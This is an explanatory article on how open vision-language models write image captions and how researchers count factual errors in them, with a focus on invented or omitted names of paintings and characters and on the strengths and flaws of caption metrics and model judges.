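# Factual errors and invented proper names in image captions by open vision-language models, compared with human captions

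## How an open vision-language model writes a caption

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text. It is commonly used for captioning, where a user supplies an image and a request such as "Describe this image", and the model writes a description of one sentence to several paragraphs. The descriptions are usually fluent but often partly false. With paintings and cartoons, a person who knows the picture would normally name it, but a model may leave the name out or give the wrong one. Researchers study these errors by comparing the models' captions with captions, labels and judgements from people. Much of this work uses open models, whose weights (the numbers fixed by training) anyone can download and run.

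### Three captions of one painting

Johannes Vermeer's *The Milkmaid* shows a woman in a yellow bodice and a blue apron pouring milk at a table beside a window. Here is a made-up example of three captions for it:

- "*The Milkmaid* by Johannes Vermeer. A woman in a yellow bodice pours milk into a bowl beside a window."
- "*The Lacemaker* by Johannes Vermeer. A woman in a yellow bodice pours milk into a bowl beside a window."
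- "An oil painting of a woman in a yellow bodice pouring milk into a bowl beside a window."

The first caption has the right name. The second has an invented name. *The Lacemaker* is a real painting by Vermeer, but it is not the one shown. A title, artist, character, person or place counts as "invented" if it is wrong for the image, even if it exists elsewhere. The third caption omits the name. It is entirely true, so someone who counted only false statements would give it full marks, but it doesn't much help a reader identify the picture.

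If one of the captions gave the woman a red bodice or put two women at the table, that would be an ordinary visual error, which anyone looking at the picture could catch without having heard of Vermeer. A reader would need a catalogue to catch the wrong title, *The Lacemaker*. A caption can also give the right title and the wrong color for the bodice.

Rawte, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, made a finer list. Four annotators went through 2,000 captions of news images from the New York Times's Twitter account and settled on eight types of error. Two types concern names. In the examples, one caption identified Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as Sergey Brin of Google, and another placed a cliff in Newfoundland in Brittany. A viewer can check the other six types against the picture. They include a building that is not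 there, a skateboarder described as a surfer, a wrong count of people and misread lettering. The models date from 2023, so their error rates are out of date, but the types are still useful. The list has no type for an omitted name.

### From the picture to the language model

The vision encoder first cuts the image into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch looks like in its surroundings. CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT are the most popular encoders, according to the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026).

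The patches limit how much detail the model receives. Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps*, captioned paintings with Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model from Alibaba that uses one vector for every square of 28 × 28 pixels. A reproduction of *The Milkmaid* 896 pixels wide and 1,008 high would become a grid of 32 by 36, or 1,152 vectors. The researchers' set-up rescaled every picture to between 256 and 1,280 vectors, or at most about a million pixels. A hundred-megapixel museum scan would lose about 99% of its pixels before the encoder ran, and a small signature might well disappear. Newer encoders accept larger images. AI4Industry's *MoonViT-V2*, a third-party copy of the encoder in Moonshot AI's much larger model Kimi K3, merges patches of 14 × 14 pixels two by two, so each vector also covers 28 × 28 pixels, but it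 takes images up to about 3,584 pixels on a side, or 16,384 vectors.

The language model cannot use these vectors as they stand. It works with vectors of its own, one for each token of text, a token being a word or a piece of a word. A projector, usually a small neural network, converts the patch vectors into the language model's format. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole arrangement in three steps:

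V = E(x)

Z = P(V)

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

Here x is the image, E the encoder, V the patch vectors, P the projector and Z the projector's output. The prompt is q, its token vectors are emb(q), the language model is f and the answer is a. The square brackets join the two sets of vectors end to end in one sequence. The language model then processes a piece of the picture the same way it processes a word.

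The visual parts are tiny compared with the language model. Lee and colleagues used a projector of 50 million parameters to connect an encoder of about 400 million to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model of 743 billion, and trained only the projector. According to Moonshot's model page *Kimi K3*, the encoder has 401 million of that model's 2.8 trillion parameters, or about one in 7,000. Training only the projector is an old method, and most developers now train the encoder and the language model together. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes mixing images and text in a constant ratio throughout training, instead of adding the images late.

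Much of the recognition of plain objects seems to happen before the language model starts. Lee and colleagues estimated which word each patch's vector pointed to at each layer for an image of a dog on grass. The dog's patches already pointed to "dog" at layer 12 of 78. A simple classifier that used only the projector's output scored 0.96 at separating object from background, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. The language model's layers added at most 0.03.

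### One token at a time

The language model then writes the caption. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (about 160,000 tokens in Kimi K3), the software picks one, and the chosen token joins the sequence before the next step. For a caption made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the probability is a product:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | x, q) = p(t₁ | Z, q) × p(t₂ | Z, q, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | Z, q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

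Every token therefore depends on the image, the prompt and all the words already written. This matters for names because most names take several tokens. Suppose a caption of the Vermeer has reached "The". "Lace" may be only slightly less probable than "Milk" as the next token, but once the model has written "Lace", "maker" will follow almost regardless of what the picture shows. The model does not look the title up in a separate step. Many current models write out reasoning before the answer, which gives them a chance to correct a bad guess, though they generate the reasoning token by token too.

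The software can choose the most probable token every time, or it can draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. With random draws, two runs on the same picture may produce different captions. Rawte and colleagues ran one photograph of Altman twice through Kosmos-2, a 2023 model. The first caption named Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, and the second named Sergey Brin. Both men come from the same part of the technology business, which is roughly what one would expect if the model had picked up the kind of person from the photograph but could not reliably identify the individual.

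### Where a name can come from

Under the formula, everything in a caption comes from the image, the prompt or the weights. In practice, a name can get into a caption in four ways.

A proper name in a caption can come from the look of the picture if training has linked that look to the name, which depends on whether the training captions contained the name. In the study by Fanelli and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-2B gave the right title and artist for the *Mona Lisa* and *The Starry Night*.

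A name can also appear in the image as text, such as a signature, a title card or a shop sign, which the model has to read. Text does get through the projector. Lee and colleagues trained their projector partly on 16,384 mathematics problems turned into images, which the model could solve only by reading them from the picture. But models can misread text. One that Rawte and colleagues tested turned the word "GIRL" on a pregnancy scan into the name "julian".

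The prompt may already contain the name. For example, "Describe this Vermeer" names the artist. A file name such as milkmaid_vermeer.jpg can affect the caption only if the software copies it into the prompt, because the model receives only the prompt and the image's pixels. Anyone testing whether a model recognises a picture first has to make sure that the prompt doesn't contain the name.

The language model's habits also shape the caption. After "This famous painting by", it is likely to name a famous painter, whatever the picture shows. Lee and colleagues measured how far such habits go by giving GLM-5.2 the same questions with and without the image. On MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, it scored 42.3% without the pictures and 56.8% with them, while guessing would give 12.2%. On the art questions in the related MMMU test, it scored 63.3% without the pictures and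 56.7% with them. That test has only about thirty questions per subject, so the drop amounts to a couple of answers and means little, but the 63.3% is striking. Answering multiple-choice questions differs from writing captions, and the answer options give away a lot. Still, a language model can evidently produce a great deal of correct-sounding art history without seeing the picture.

Fanelli and colleagues estimated how much of the evidence for each artist's name in a caption came from the image rather than from the text already written. The image's share averaged 0.93 for correct names and 0.85 for wrong ones. They found no such difference for titles. They call the link between the image's share and correctness weak, and it disappeared when they compared each name with the rest of the same painting's caption, so it would not work for spotting wrong names.

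### Why a title is harder than "woman"

A viewer can find the evidence for the word "woman" in the picture, and a test can check the word by comparing the caption with the image. The title, however, is a name that someone gave the work at some point and a catalogue recorded. The woman in Vermeer's painting is a kitchen maid, not a milkmaid, so careful looking would, if anything, lead a viewer away from the usual English title, *The Milkmaid*.

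An artist's name lies somewhere in between. Nothing in the picture need spell it out, but a painter's way of handling light and colour recurs from canvas to canvas, and a model can learn it from many examples. A title belongs to one picture. (A cartoon character is closer to the artist in this respect, since the same design turns up in thousands of frames.)

The results from Fanelli and colleagues fit this. They took the 1,000 most-viewed paintings on WikiArt, an online collection, and gave Qwen2-VL-2B the prompt "Describe the content and style of this image." A language model then extracted the artists and titles from the captions and compared them with the record. About 82% of the artists were correct, compared with about 28% of the titles. Typically the title was plausible but wrong. Qwen2-VL-2B identified Manet's *Luncheon on the Grass* as *Olympia*, another Manet painting in which a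 naked woman looks out at the viewer. In another case it also got the artist wrong, attributing a snow scene by Manet to Monet.

Those percentages must be shares of the names the model gave, not of all the paintings, because the 1,000 captions contained only 726 mentions of any artist, title, date or provenance. At least 274 captions therefore had none of these. That is a lot of omissions for some of the best-known paintings, although the prompt did not ask for names. The study used one small model and had another model do the grading, so the exact figures call for some caution, but the gap between 82% and 28% is too wide for these limitations to explain.

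### What "open" means, and which models are open

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses "open-weight" on its page *Open-weight models* for releases in which a model's core parameters are public. This is the usual sense of "open", but a fairly weak one, because the training data may still be private. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) distinguishes levels of openness among embedding models, which turn images and text into vectors for search and do not write captions. Google and Amazon offer theirs only through a paid interface. Alibaba, Tencent and NVIDIA release weights but withhold the full data, recipes and code of the later training stages. A fully open release includes those as well. The same distinctions apply to captioning models, and they affect what can be checked about names. Anyone with the weights can test whether a model names *The Milkmaid*, but they need the training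 captions to find out whether the title ever appeared there.

Molmo 3 is the fullest release among the current open families. It comes from Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle. Wiggers's *Molmo 3* (2026) announced it on 3 December 2026 with open weights, data and code, though the training code was still to come a day later, according to 智东西's *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026). The two versions have 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the larger runs on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

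TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported the open release of a fourth-generation Qwen model on 4 December. Qwen's model page lists image and text input and an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. DeepSeek has released a vision version of its V4 Flash model under the similarly permissive MIT licence. Kimi K3 has Moonshot's own licence. Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, uses the Muse Model License. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta attaches "limited commercial terms" to the weights and recommends two linked Mac Studio computers for running the model at home.

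Research on captions lags well behind these releases. Fanelli and colleagues published in June 2026 but used a 2-billion-parameter model from 2024, so their 28% figure for titles is weak evidence of how often Qwen4 or Kimi K3 would get a title right.

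## How factual errors in captions are counted

Fanelli and colleagues could check the titles in their captions because WikiArt records the title of every painting they used. Most studies of caption errors have no such record and do not check names at all. Researchers compare the caption with what people wrote about the image or with what people can see in it. These methods vary a lot in how closely they check individual facts. With some, a wrong title barely changes the result, and some would even count a correct title as an error.

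### Word overlap and image-text similarity

The oldest automatic scores compare a model's caption with reference captions, which people have written for the same image. CIDEr, which dates from 2015, breaks both texts into single words and runs of two, three and four words. A run weighs more the rarer it is across all the references, so "a" counts for almost nothing and "bodice" for a lot. For each length of run, the weights form one vector for the caption, c, and one for the reference, r. CIDEr takes the cosine of the angle between them:

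cos(c, r) = (c · r) / (|c| × |r|)

The cosine is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no runs in common. The final score is the average cosine over the four lengths and all the references, usually multiplied by ten.

Suppose the reference for Vermeer's painting is a 100-word paragraph that begins "The Milkmaid by Johannes Vermeer", and a model's caption is identical except that it has "Lacemaker" instead of "Milkmaid". Only two of the caption's 99 two-word runs include the title word, so if all runs have equal weight, the cosine is 97/99, or 0.98. It is also 0.98 for runs of three and four words. The title matters more among single words because it is rare. If the paragraph has 50 other content words with a weight of 3 each, and each title word has a weight of 7, the cosine for single words is (50 × 3²) / (50 × 3² + 7²) = 450/499, or 0.90. The average of the four cosines is 0.96, so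 the caption with the wrong title scores 9.6, compared with 10 for the right title.

The wrong title would lower the score more in a one-sentence caption. But a true caption in different words would score far lower than either. "Vermeer's *Milkmaid*, in which a maid fills a dish" contains nothing false but shares hardly any runs of words with the reference. If the reference leaves out the title, the captions with the right and wrong titles score the same (assuming both title words are equally rare), and a caption with no title scores slightly higher.

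CLIPScore, from 2021, needs no reference caption. It uses CLIP, which has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. CLIP is trained so that the vectors of a picture and its caption point in similar directions, and CLIPScore is a rescaled cosine between the two. A single vector represents the whole caption, so replacing one word with a similar one usually changes the vector only a little. CLIP may have learned the title of a painting as famous as *The Milkmaid*, but either "The Lacemaker" or "The Milkmaid" would suit most pictures of a woman at work. The original CLIP also reads at most 77 tokens, so a title at the end of a long paragraph doesn't affect the score.

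Neither kind of score matches human judgments well. The usual measure of agreement is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct text scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Unblocking Fine-Grained Evaluation of Detailed Captions* (Gordon, Bitton and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.48 for CLIPScore on sentences that people had labelled as right or wrong, and 0.59 and 0.56 on two older collections.

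Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, ran the same kind of test on captions of short videos. A score modelled on CIDEr reached 0.528 at separating the captions that reviewers accepted from those they rejected. Caption length alone reached 0.524, and BLEU-4, an older score based on matching runs of up to four words, reached 0.510. The reason is fairly clear. When reviewers corrected a caption, they kept a median of 93.5% of its tokens, so the right and wrong versions are mostly the same text.

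### Judging each sentence

People can check a caption's facts much more reliably one sentence at a time. For their test set DOCCI-Critique, Gordon and colleagues took 100 images from DOCCI, a collection of real-life scenes with detailed human descriptions, and had 14 models write a paragraph about each. The 1,400 captions contain 10,216 sentences. Five paid annotators marked each sentence as supported by the image, contradicted by it, impossible to verify, or not in need of checking, and they had to explain every objection. A sentence counts as wrong if most of the five called it contradicted or unverifiable.

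One caption in the set mentions eight flamingos. All five annotators objected, and three of them wrote that there were eleven. Only two objected to the next sentence, which places trees in the background, so it would not count as an error under the majority rule. Gordon and colleagues do not report how often the five agreed, so it is hard to tell how many verdicts were decided by three votes to two.

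The open models got 13% to 52% of their sentences wrong, with Qwen2-VL-7B and one version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B lowest and MiniGPT-4 highest. The closed GPT-4o got 3% wrong. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing ways of counting.

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) labelled far more sentences, about 93,000 from ten captioning models, including some newer ones. The images come from the web and from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The older open models got up to 26.6% of their sentences wrong. Llama 4 Scout got 14.8% wrong, Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) 9.9% and Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) 7.8%, compared with 6.5% for the closed GPT-5. A single annotator labelled the Gemma and Qwen 2.5 captions. The researchers rechecked 539 sentences from the whole set and found 97% of the labels correct. Labelling errors at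 that rate hardly matter for a figure like 26.6%, but they make a gap of one or two points between the best models meaningless.

Most of the models made more errors on illustrations and on images dominated by text than on pictures of buildings and scenery. Saito and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few images of the first two kinds. If so, error rates measured on photographs probably understate how often models make errors on paintings and cartoons.

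Neither test set was designed for names, and they would count names differently. Under DOCCI-Critique's rules, an annotator who doesn't know Vermeer's painting would have to call any title unverifiable, so the right title could count as an error just like the wrong one. HalDec-Bench doesn't count sentences that annotators label as impossible to judge, so both titles would probably be left out. Some of its prompts also told the model to include only what was clearly visible, which discouraged names.

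Gordon and colleagues had annotators record whether each sentence makes a claim about the image or only about the world in general. They suggest using this label to send sentences to different checkers, one with the image and one with reference knowledge. This approach would suit titles well, but they have not yet tried it.

### Checklists and questions

Researchers can find false statements by judging a caption's sentences, but to find omissions, such as a missing title, they also need a list of what the caption should contain.

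Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, built such lists for 300 images. A person wrote a long description of each image, a second person reviewed it, and the researchers broke it into short statements and checked them by hand. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model that does not receive the image, then compares a model's caption with the list. It marks each item as right, wrong or not mentioned, which gives two scores:

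coverage = 100 × (right + wrong) / (right + wrong + not mentioned)

precision = 100 × right / (right + wrong)

If a list has ten items and a caption gets six right, gets one wrong and leaves out three, its coverage is 70 and its precision is 86. Coverage differs from recall because a wrong statement raises coverage as much as a right one.

Ten open models scored between 41.2 and 68.5 on coverage and between 45.1 and 86.1 on precision. Qwen3-VL-32B was the best on both. A larger model did not always cover more. The InternVL3.5 model with 1 billion parameters covered slightly more than the one with 8 billion (48.3 against 46.5) but got more of it wrong (a precision of 65.2 against 72.6), a difference that a single combined score would hide.

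Liu and colleagues describe precision as the share of all the caption's claims that are correct, but the formula includes only claims that match an item on the list. If a caption mentions a dog that isn't in the picture and no item on the list concerns dogs, the caption's precision stays the same. An invented title would usually leave precision unchanged too. The human writers had instructions to describe only what is objectively visible, so a title would be on the list only if it appeared as text in the image.

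Questions can test for a particular fact more directly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, assembled 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, or about 50 per image. OpenAI models drafted the questions. People then reviewed every question on which two checking models disagreed with each other or with the drafted answer. Qwen2.5-72B answers the questions from the caption alone. Except on yes-or-no questions, it can also choose "Cannot answer from the caption". The score for each question is:

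- 1 for the right answer
- 0 for a wrong answer
- 1/K + 0.05 for "Cannot answer", where K is the number of real options

With four options, "Cannot answer" earns 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 average for guessing. If a question asked for the title of Vermeer's *The Milkmaid*, a caption that gave it would earn 1, a caption with no title 0.30, and a caption that named *The Lacemaker* 0. This order seems right, since a missing title is less harmful than a false one. However, the questions cover everyday photographs, documents, product pages and scenes for robots, not art.

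Yang and colleagues also removed questions that a language model could answer without evidence. They put each question to Qwen2.5-72B ten times with no image or caption, shuffling the options each time, and discarded those it answered correctly more often than chance would predict. A test of art titles would need the same filter, because GLM-5.2 answered art questions well without seeing the pictures.

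When asked to "Describe this image in detail", the open model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored 87.0, close to GPT-5's 90.3, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 66.0. Qwen3-VL scored about 11 points higher when it answered questions from the images instead of its own captions, so the captions had left out or misreported things it could recognise. Lengthening captions from about 21 to about 317 words raised scores by an average of 33.8 points, but lengthening them further to 471 words added only 0.35 points.

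### Correcting the caption

The most thorough check is to have a person correct the caption. Khedia and colleagues had annotators do this in August 2026 with captions of 196 video clips, most of them about ten seconds long, and published the results in October. Six recent models wrote an overview of each clip and a timeline of about four segments, or windows. Annotators corrected every material error and labelled it by type, and a second reviewer checked their work. The error rates don't carry over to still images, because a model captioning video must also follow actions and camera movement.

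In the window-by-window reading, the share of captions with at least one factual error ranged from 24.9% for the closed Qwen3.8-Max to 46.4% for the open Qwen3.8-27B. Kimi K3, also open, had factual errors in 33.5% of its captions. These differences suggest that recent models still vary a good deal, though no two people annotated the same captions independently. The second reviewer changed only 20 of 1,143 verdicts on the overviews, but had already seen the first annotator's decisions, so the small number of changes is weak evidence that two people working separately would agree.

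Corrections show what kinds of errors a model makes as well as how often it makes them. Qwen3.8-27B and the closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar shares of overviews that needed no correction (54.1% and 58.7%), but Qwen3.8-27B made more factual errors, while Gemini left out more and did worse at dividing clips into events.

However, the size of a correction is a poor measure of its importance. Khedia and colleagues call a caption's errors critical if a reviewer had to rewrite nearly all the text of at least one window. Changing "Lacemaker" to "Milkmaid" replaces only one word, so it would count as a minor repair even though it changes which painting the caption is about.

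The rules for names are also strict, because "unsupported inference" includes identifying someone from outside knowledge. A caption that correctly names a famous person would therefore contain an error unless something in the video, such as a name on the screen, supported the identification. This is reasonable when testing what a model can see, but it makes the results useless for measuring whether the model can recognize who or what is shown.

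### What to count

Even when everyone agrees on which statements are wrong, the error rate depends on the unit. The human verdicts from Gordon and colleagues show how much:

| Model | Sentences per caption | Correct sentences | Captions with no wrong sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 2.0 | 82% | 71% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 6.4 | 82% | 41% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 6.6 | 83% | 31% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.8 | 87% | 41% |
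| GPT-4o (closed) | 6.2 | 97% | 83% |

Qwen2-VL-7B has a lower error rate per sentence than mPLUG-Owl3-7B. Its error rate per caption is much higher because it writes nearly five times as many sentences, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. The last column is useful to someone who wants captions that need no editing, but a model can also do well on it by writing very little.

The share of correct sentences does not determine the share of error-free captions, because errors tend to cluster. If each sentence by Qwen2-VL-7B had an independent 87% chance of being right, only about a quarter of its captions would be free of errors, but 41% were. Khedia and colleagues found the same pattern in video. Among 250 captions with exactly four windows, if errors were independent, about 54 would have had no rejected window and 4 would have had all four rejected. The actual numbers were 107 and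 34. One misunderstanding can make several statements wrong, and some clips are harder than others.

The error count also depends on how closely annotators read. In the video study, they recorded factual errors in 23.3% of the overviews, but in 33.9% of the captions when they went through them window by window. For errors about camera movement, the rates were 2.7% and 12.8%. Part of the gap arises because the timelines are longer than the overviews and contain more claims, including explicit ones about the camera.

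Other tests count objects. CHAIR, a measure from 2018, compares the object words in captions of COCO photographs with a human list of the objects present. *OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) gives CHAIR's two rates as the share of mentioned objects that are absent and the share of sentences that mention an absent object. A model can lower both by mentioning fewer objects. In OVFact's own method, which doesn't need the human list, a language model extracts the objects from the caption and other models search for each one in the image. These models may find a woman or a bowl, but they can't find a title because it isn't an object.

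All of this assumes that mentioning an object means claiming that it is there. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, show that this is often untrue. "A bench for people to sit on" doesn't claim that there are people in the picture. Their test set, NAME-Bench, has nothing to do with proper names. The letters stand for "Non-Assertive Mention Evaluation". It contains 25,497 mentions of objects from the captions of five open models, including four kinds that make no claim of presence:

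- purpose, as in the bench example
- depiction ("a painting of a ship")
- negation ("no cars are visible")
- hedging ("possibly a remote control")

CHAIR and THRONE each counted about half of these harmless mentions as errors. THRONE is a newer measure in which a language model judges whether the caption implies that an object is present. It handled negation well but failed on more than half of the hedged and depicted objects. Harmless mentions are rare, but real errors have become rare too. In captions by LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B, 4.4% of object mentions made no claim, while 5.7% of the mentions that did make a claim were false. Counting half of the harmless mentions as errors would add roughly two percentage points to the error rate.

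The same problem would arise with names. A program that only searches captions for names would treat "in the style of Vermeer" and "possibly by Vermeer" the same as "by Vermeer", even though only the last is a definite statement that Vermeer painted the picture.

### Using a model as the judge

Human checking is slow, so many studies use a language model to grade captions instead. Qwen2.5-72B does this from text alone in CAPEval and CaptionQA. Yang and colleagues tested it by giving it questions without a caption. It chose "Cannot answer" 92.6% of the time and picked an answer without evidence the other 7.4%. GPT-5 was somewhat more accurate, but about a hundred times slower.

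Other judges also receive the image. Gordon and colleagues trained one, VNLI-Critique, by fine-tuning Google's open model PaliGemma 2 on captions that people had labelled sentence by sentence. Given the image, a sentence and the part of the caption before it, VNLI-Critique answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the sentence fits the image. With a second prompt, it explains the error. On DOCCI-Critique its AUC was 0.93, and people accepted 73% of its explanations. On captions of charts, which were not in its training data, the AUC fell to 0.73.

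Ranking models in the same order as people do is weak evidence that a judge is accurate, though researchers often cite it. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an AUC of only 0.73 on single sentences in DOCCI-Critique, yet its ranking of the 14 models by correct sentences had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order. The models differed so much in quality that even an inaccurate judge could rank them. Its error rates were much less reliable. It rated 75% of Qwen2-VL-7B's captions as entirely correct, compared with 41% for people and 45% for VNLI-Critique.

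Judging gets harder as captions improve. Saito and colleagues tested 21 models as judges on their labelled sentences. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average AUC, at 0.80, and the best open model, the largest Llama 4, had 0.72. No judge scored above 0.62 on captions written by Gemini 3 Pro, because the remaining errors were subtle. Judges were also lenient towards their own captions. The smaller Llama 4 scored 0.79 on captions by LLaVA-NeXT but 0.60 on its own.

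Two further biases could matter for names. The two judges that Saito and colleagues examined gave higher marks to sentences near the start of a caption, whether or not they were true, even though they received each sentence without its position. The researchers also paired sentences with random images and measured the probability that Llama 4 assigned to the wording. The false sentences had a higher probability than the true ones, which suggests that many errors are phrases a language model would rate as likely. "*The Lacemaker* by Johannes Vermeer" is a very plausible phrase and would probably come first in the caption, so a judge that can't recognize the painting may well accept it.

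A judge that checks for false statements will also miss omitted names. Gordon and colleagues used VNLI-Critique to find errors in existing synthetic captions and a second model to rewrite the faulty sentences. One caption describes an anime picture of "a young man with short brown hair" and quotes a line of text in the picture signed by Shu Ouma, probably the character shown. The system corrected the position of the text, the direction of the light and a claim about the man's hands, but the revised caption still calls him "a young man" instead of naming him.

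## How named characters in captions are scored

In *CAPability*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) recorded the correct name of the character in almost 900 pictures, so their judge can count omitted names as well as wrong ones. (CAPEval is by a different team.) The full test has nearly 11,000 images and videos and separately scores 12 aspects of a caption, such as colours, camera angle and lettering. Character identification, which covers real people as well as fictional characters, is the only aspect they class as a matter of knowledge.

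### Collecting and labelling the pictures

All the character pictures come from Wukong, a public collection of 100 million images with Chinese text. For aspects with a single right answer, such as a character's name, Liu and colleagues took a draft label from the picture's metadata or asked a strong vision-language model for one. They then thinned out the most frequent answers and kept the rare ones. Human annotators checked each draft and corrected mistakes, and a further human check found the labels to be more than 97% accurate. Finally, the researchers removed harmful images and balanced the set again.

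A typical label is "Raiden Shogun from the game 'Genshin Impact'". The finished set has 874 pictures and 578 names, of which 285 occur once, 290 occur twice and three occur three times. A model therefore can't do well by recognizing only a few very famous characters.

The draft labels may have made the test somewhat easier. If a model drafted the character names, characters that no model could name were probably more likely to be left out, and annotators might have accepted a plausible wrong name for a minor game character they had never heard of. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Max drafted the labels for other aspects of the test. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are also among the models tested, so they would have had an advantage if they had drafted the character names too.

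### Right, wrong or no name

Every model received the same prompt, which contains six rules and a request for a detailed paragraph. The last rule is to give the character's name if known. This is an important difference from Fanelli and colleagues' study of paintings, which used a prompt with no request for names.

GPT-4 Turbo, a closed language model from OpenAI, then compared each caption with the label. In the sample prompt that Liu and colleagues published, GPT-4 Turbo gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if the caption doesn't mention it. CAPEval later used the same three verdicts, but it has no score for characters.

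Comparing two names is much easier than checking a sentence against a picture, so the weaknesses of model judges should matter less here. Scoring is still awkward when a character has several names or several English spellings, or when a caption names the game but not the character. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge the captions by Gemini 1.5 Pro five times, and precision and recall varied by about one percentage point on average across all aspects. Two other judges ranked the models in the same order. The verdicts are therefore stable, though a judge could consistently make the same mistake about an alias.

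Suppose that a model captions N pictures and gives the right name in R of them, a wrong name in W, and no name in the rest. The scores are:

precision = R / (R + W)

recall = R / N

hit rate = (R + W) / N

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall equals the hit rate multiplied by precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. It simplifies to 2R / (N + R + W).

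These terms are from the first version of the paper, *What Is a Good Caption?* (2025). In the later version, Liu and colleagues renamed recall to "hit" and hit rate to "referring ratio". A "hit" of 9.8% in the later version and a "hit rate" of 20.3% in the first can therefore describe the same captions.

### Why precision is not enough

InternVL2.5-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, would name a character in about 203 of 1,000 pictures, getting 98 right and 105 wrong. Its precision is 98/203, or 48.3%, its recall is 98/1,000, or 9.8%, and its F1 is 196/1,203, or 16.3%.

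LLaVA-OneVision-7B had the highest precision of the 13 models that Liu and colleagues tested, at 90.9%, but its recall was only 4.6%, so it found fewer than half as many right names as InternVL2.5-8B. At those rates, it would give a name in only about 50 of the 1,000 pictures, and about nine in ten of those names would be right. A model could reach 100% precision by naming only Mickey Mouse and calling everyone else "a character".

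The table converts the published percentages into numbers per 1,000 pictures, with small rounding differences:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No name | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 46 | 4 | 950 | 90.9% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57 | 11 | 932 | 83.3% | 10.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 98 | 105 | 797 | 48.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91 | 22 | 887 | 80.8% | 16.4% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 124 | 89 | 787 | 58.3% | 20.5% |
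| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 227 | 87 | 686 | 72.1% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 281 | 70 | 649 | 80.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (closed) | 365 | 310 | 325 | 54.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (closed) | 379 | 83 | 538 | 82.0% | 51.9% |

Precision is also uncertain for a model that rarely gives names. With about 875 pictures in the real test, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's scores imply that it gave roughly 44 names, about 40 of them right. A standard 95% confidence interval for its precision runs from about 79% to 96%. Qwen2-VL-7B's precision was 83.3%, nearly eight points lower, but that is a difference of about three wrong names.

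Someone who mainly wants to avoid false names might still prefer LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Its captions are uninformative about characters, but they would include a wrong name for only about four pictures in 1,000, compared with 105 for InternVL2.5-8B.

F1 accounts for missing names, but it penalizes invented ones only lightly. Under the simplified formula, adding a name where a model previously gave none raises the expected F1 whenever the chance that the name is right exceeds half the current F1. For InternVL2.5-8B, that threshold is about 8%, so the model could improve its score with guesses of which eleven in twelve were wrong. The closed models' scores show the same weakness in F1. Gemini 1.5 Pro scores slightly higher than GPT-4o even though it gives more than four times as many wrong names.

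It is better to report right and wrong names separately. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave far fewer names than Gemini 1.5 Pro (a hit rate of 46.2% against 67.5%), but it gave slightly more right names and only about a quarter as many wrong ones. Among the open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave more than twice as many right names as InternVL2.5-8B and fewer wrong ones, so a higher hit rate doesn't have to come with more invented names.

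Larger versions of the same open model generally gave more names, but the increase varied a lot. Qwen2.5-VL's hit rate rose from 11.3% with 7 billion parameters to 31.4% with 72 billion. InternVL2.5's rose only from 20.3% to 21.3%, though its precision improved by ten points. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models have more knowledge and follow instructions better, but they did not test either explanation.

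### "Know but cannot tell"

A caption may lack a name because the model can't recognise the character, or because it recognises the character and writes "a woman with purple hair" anyway. To separate the two cases, Liu and colleagues also asked the models directly, "Who is this person in the image?" The models had to come up with the name themselves, without options to choose from. The researchers then calculated a score that they call "know but cannot tell":

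know but cannot tell = (right when asked, but wrong or missing in the caption) / (right when asked)

Qwen2-VL-72B identified 31.3% of the characters when asked, and its "know but cannot tell" score was 84.7%. At these rates, it would identify 313 characters in 1,000 pictures, but its captions would omit or misname about 265 of them. Nearly all of the 265 must be omissions, because the captions would contain only about 11 wrong names in total.

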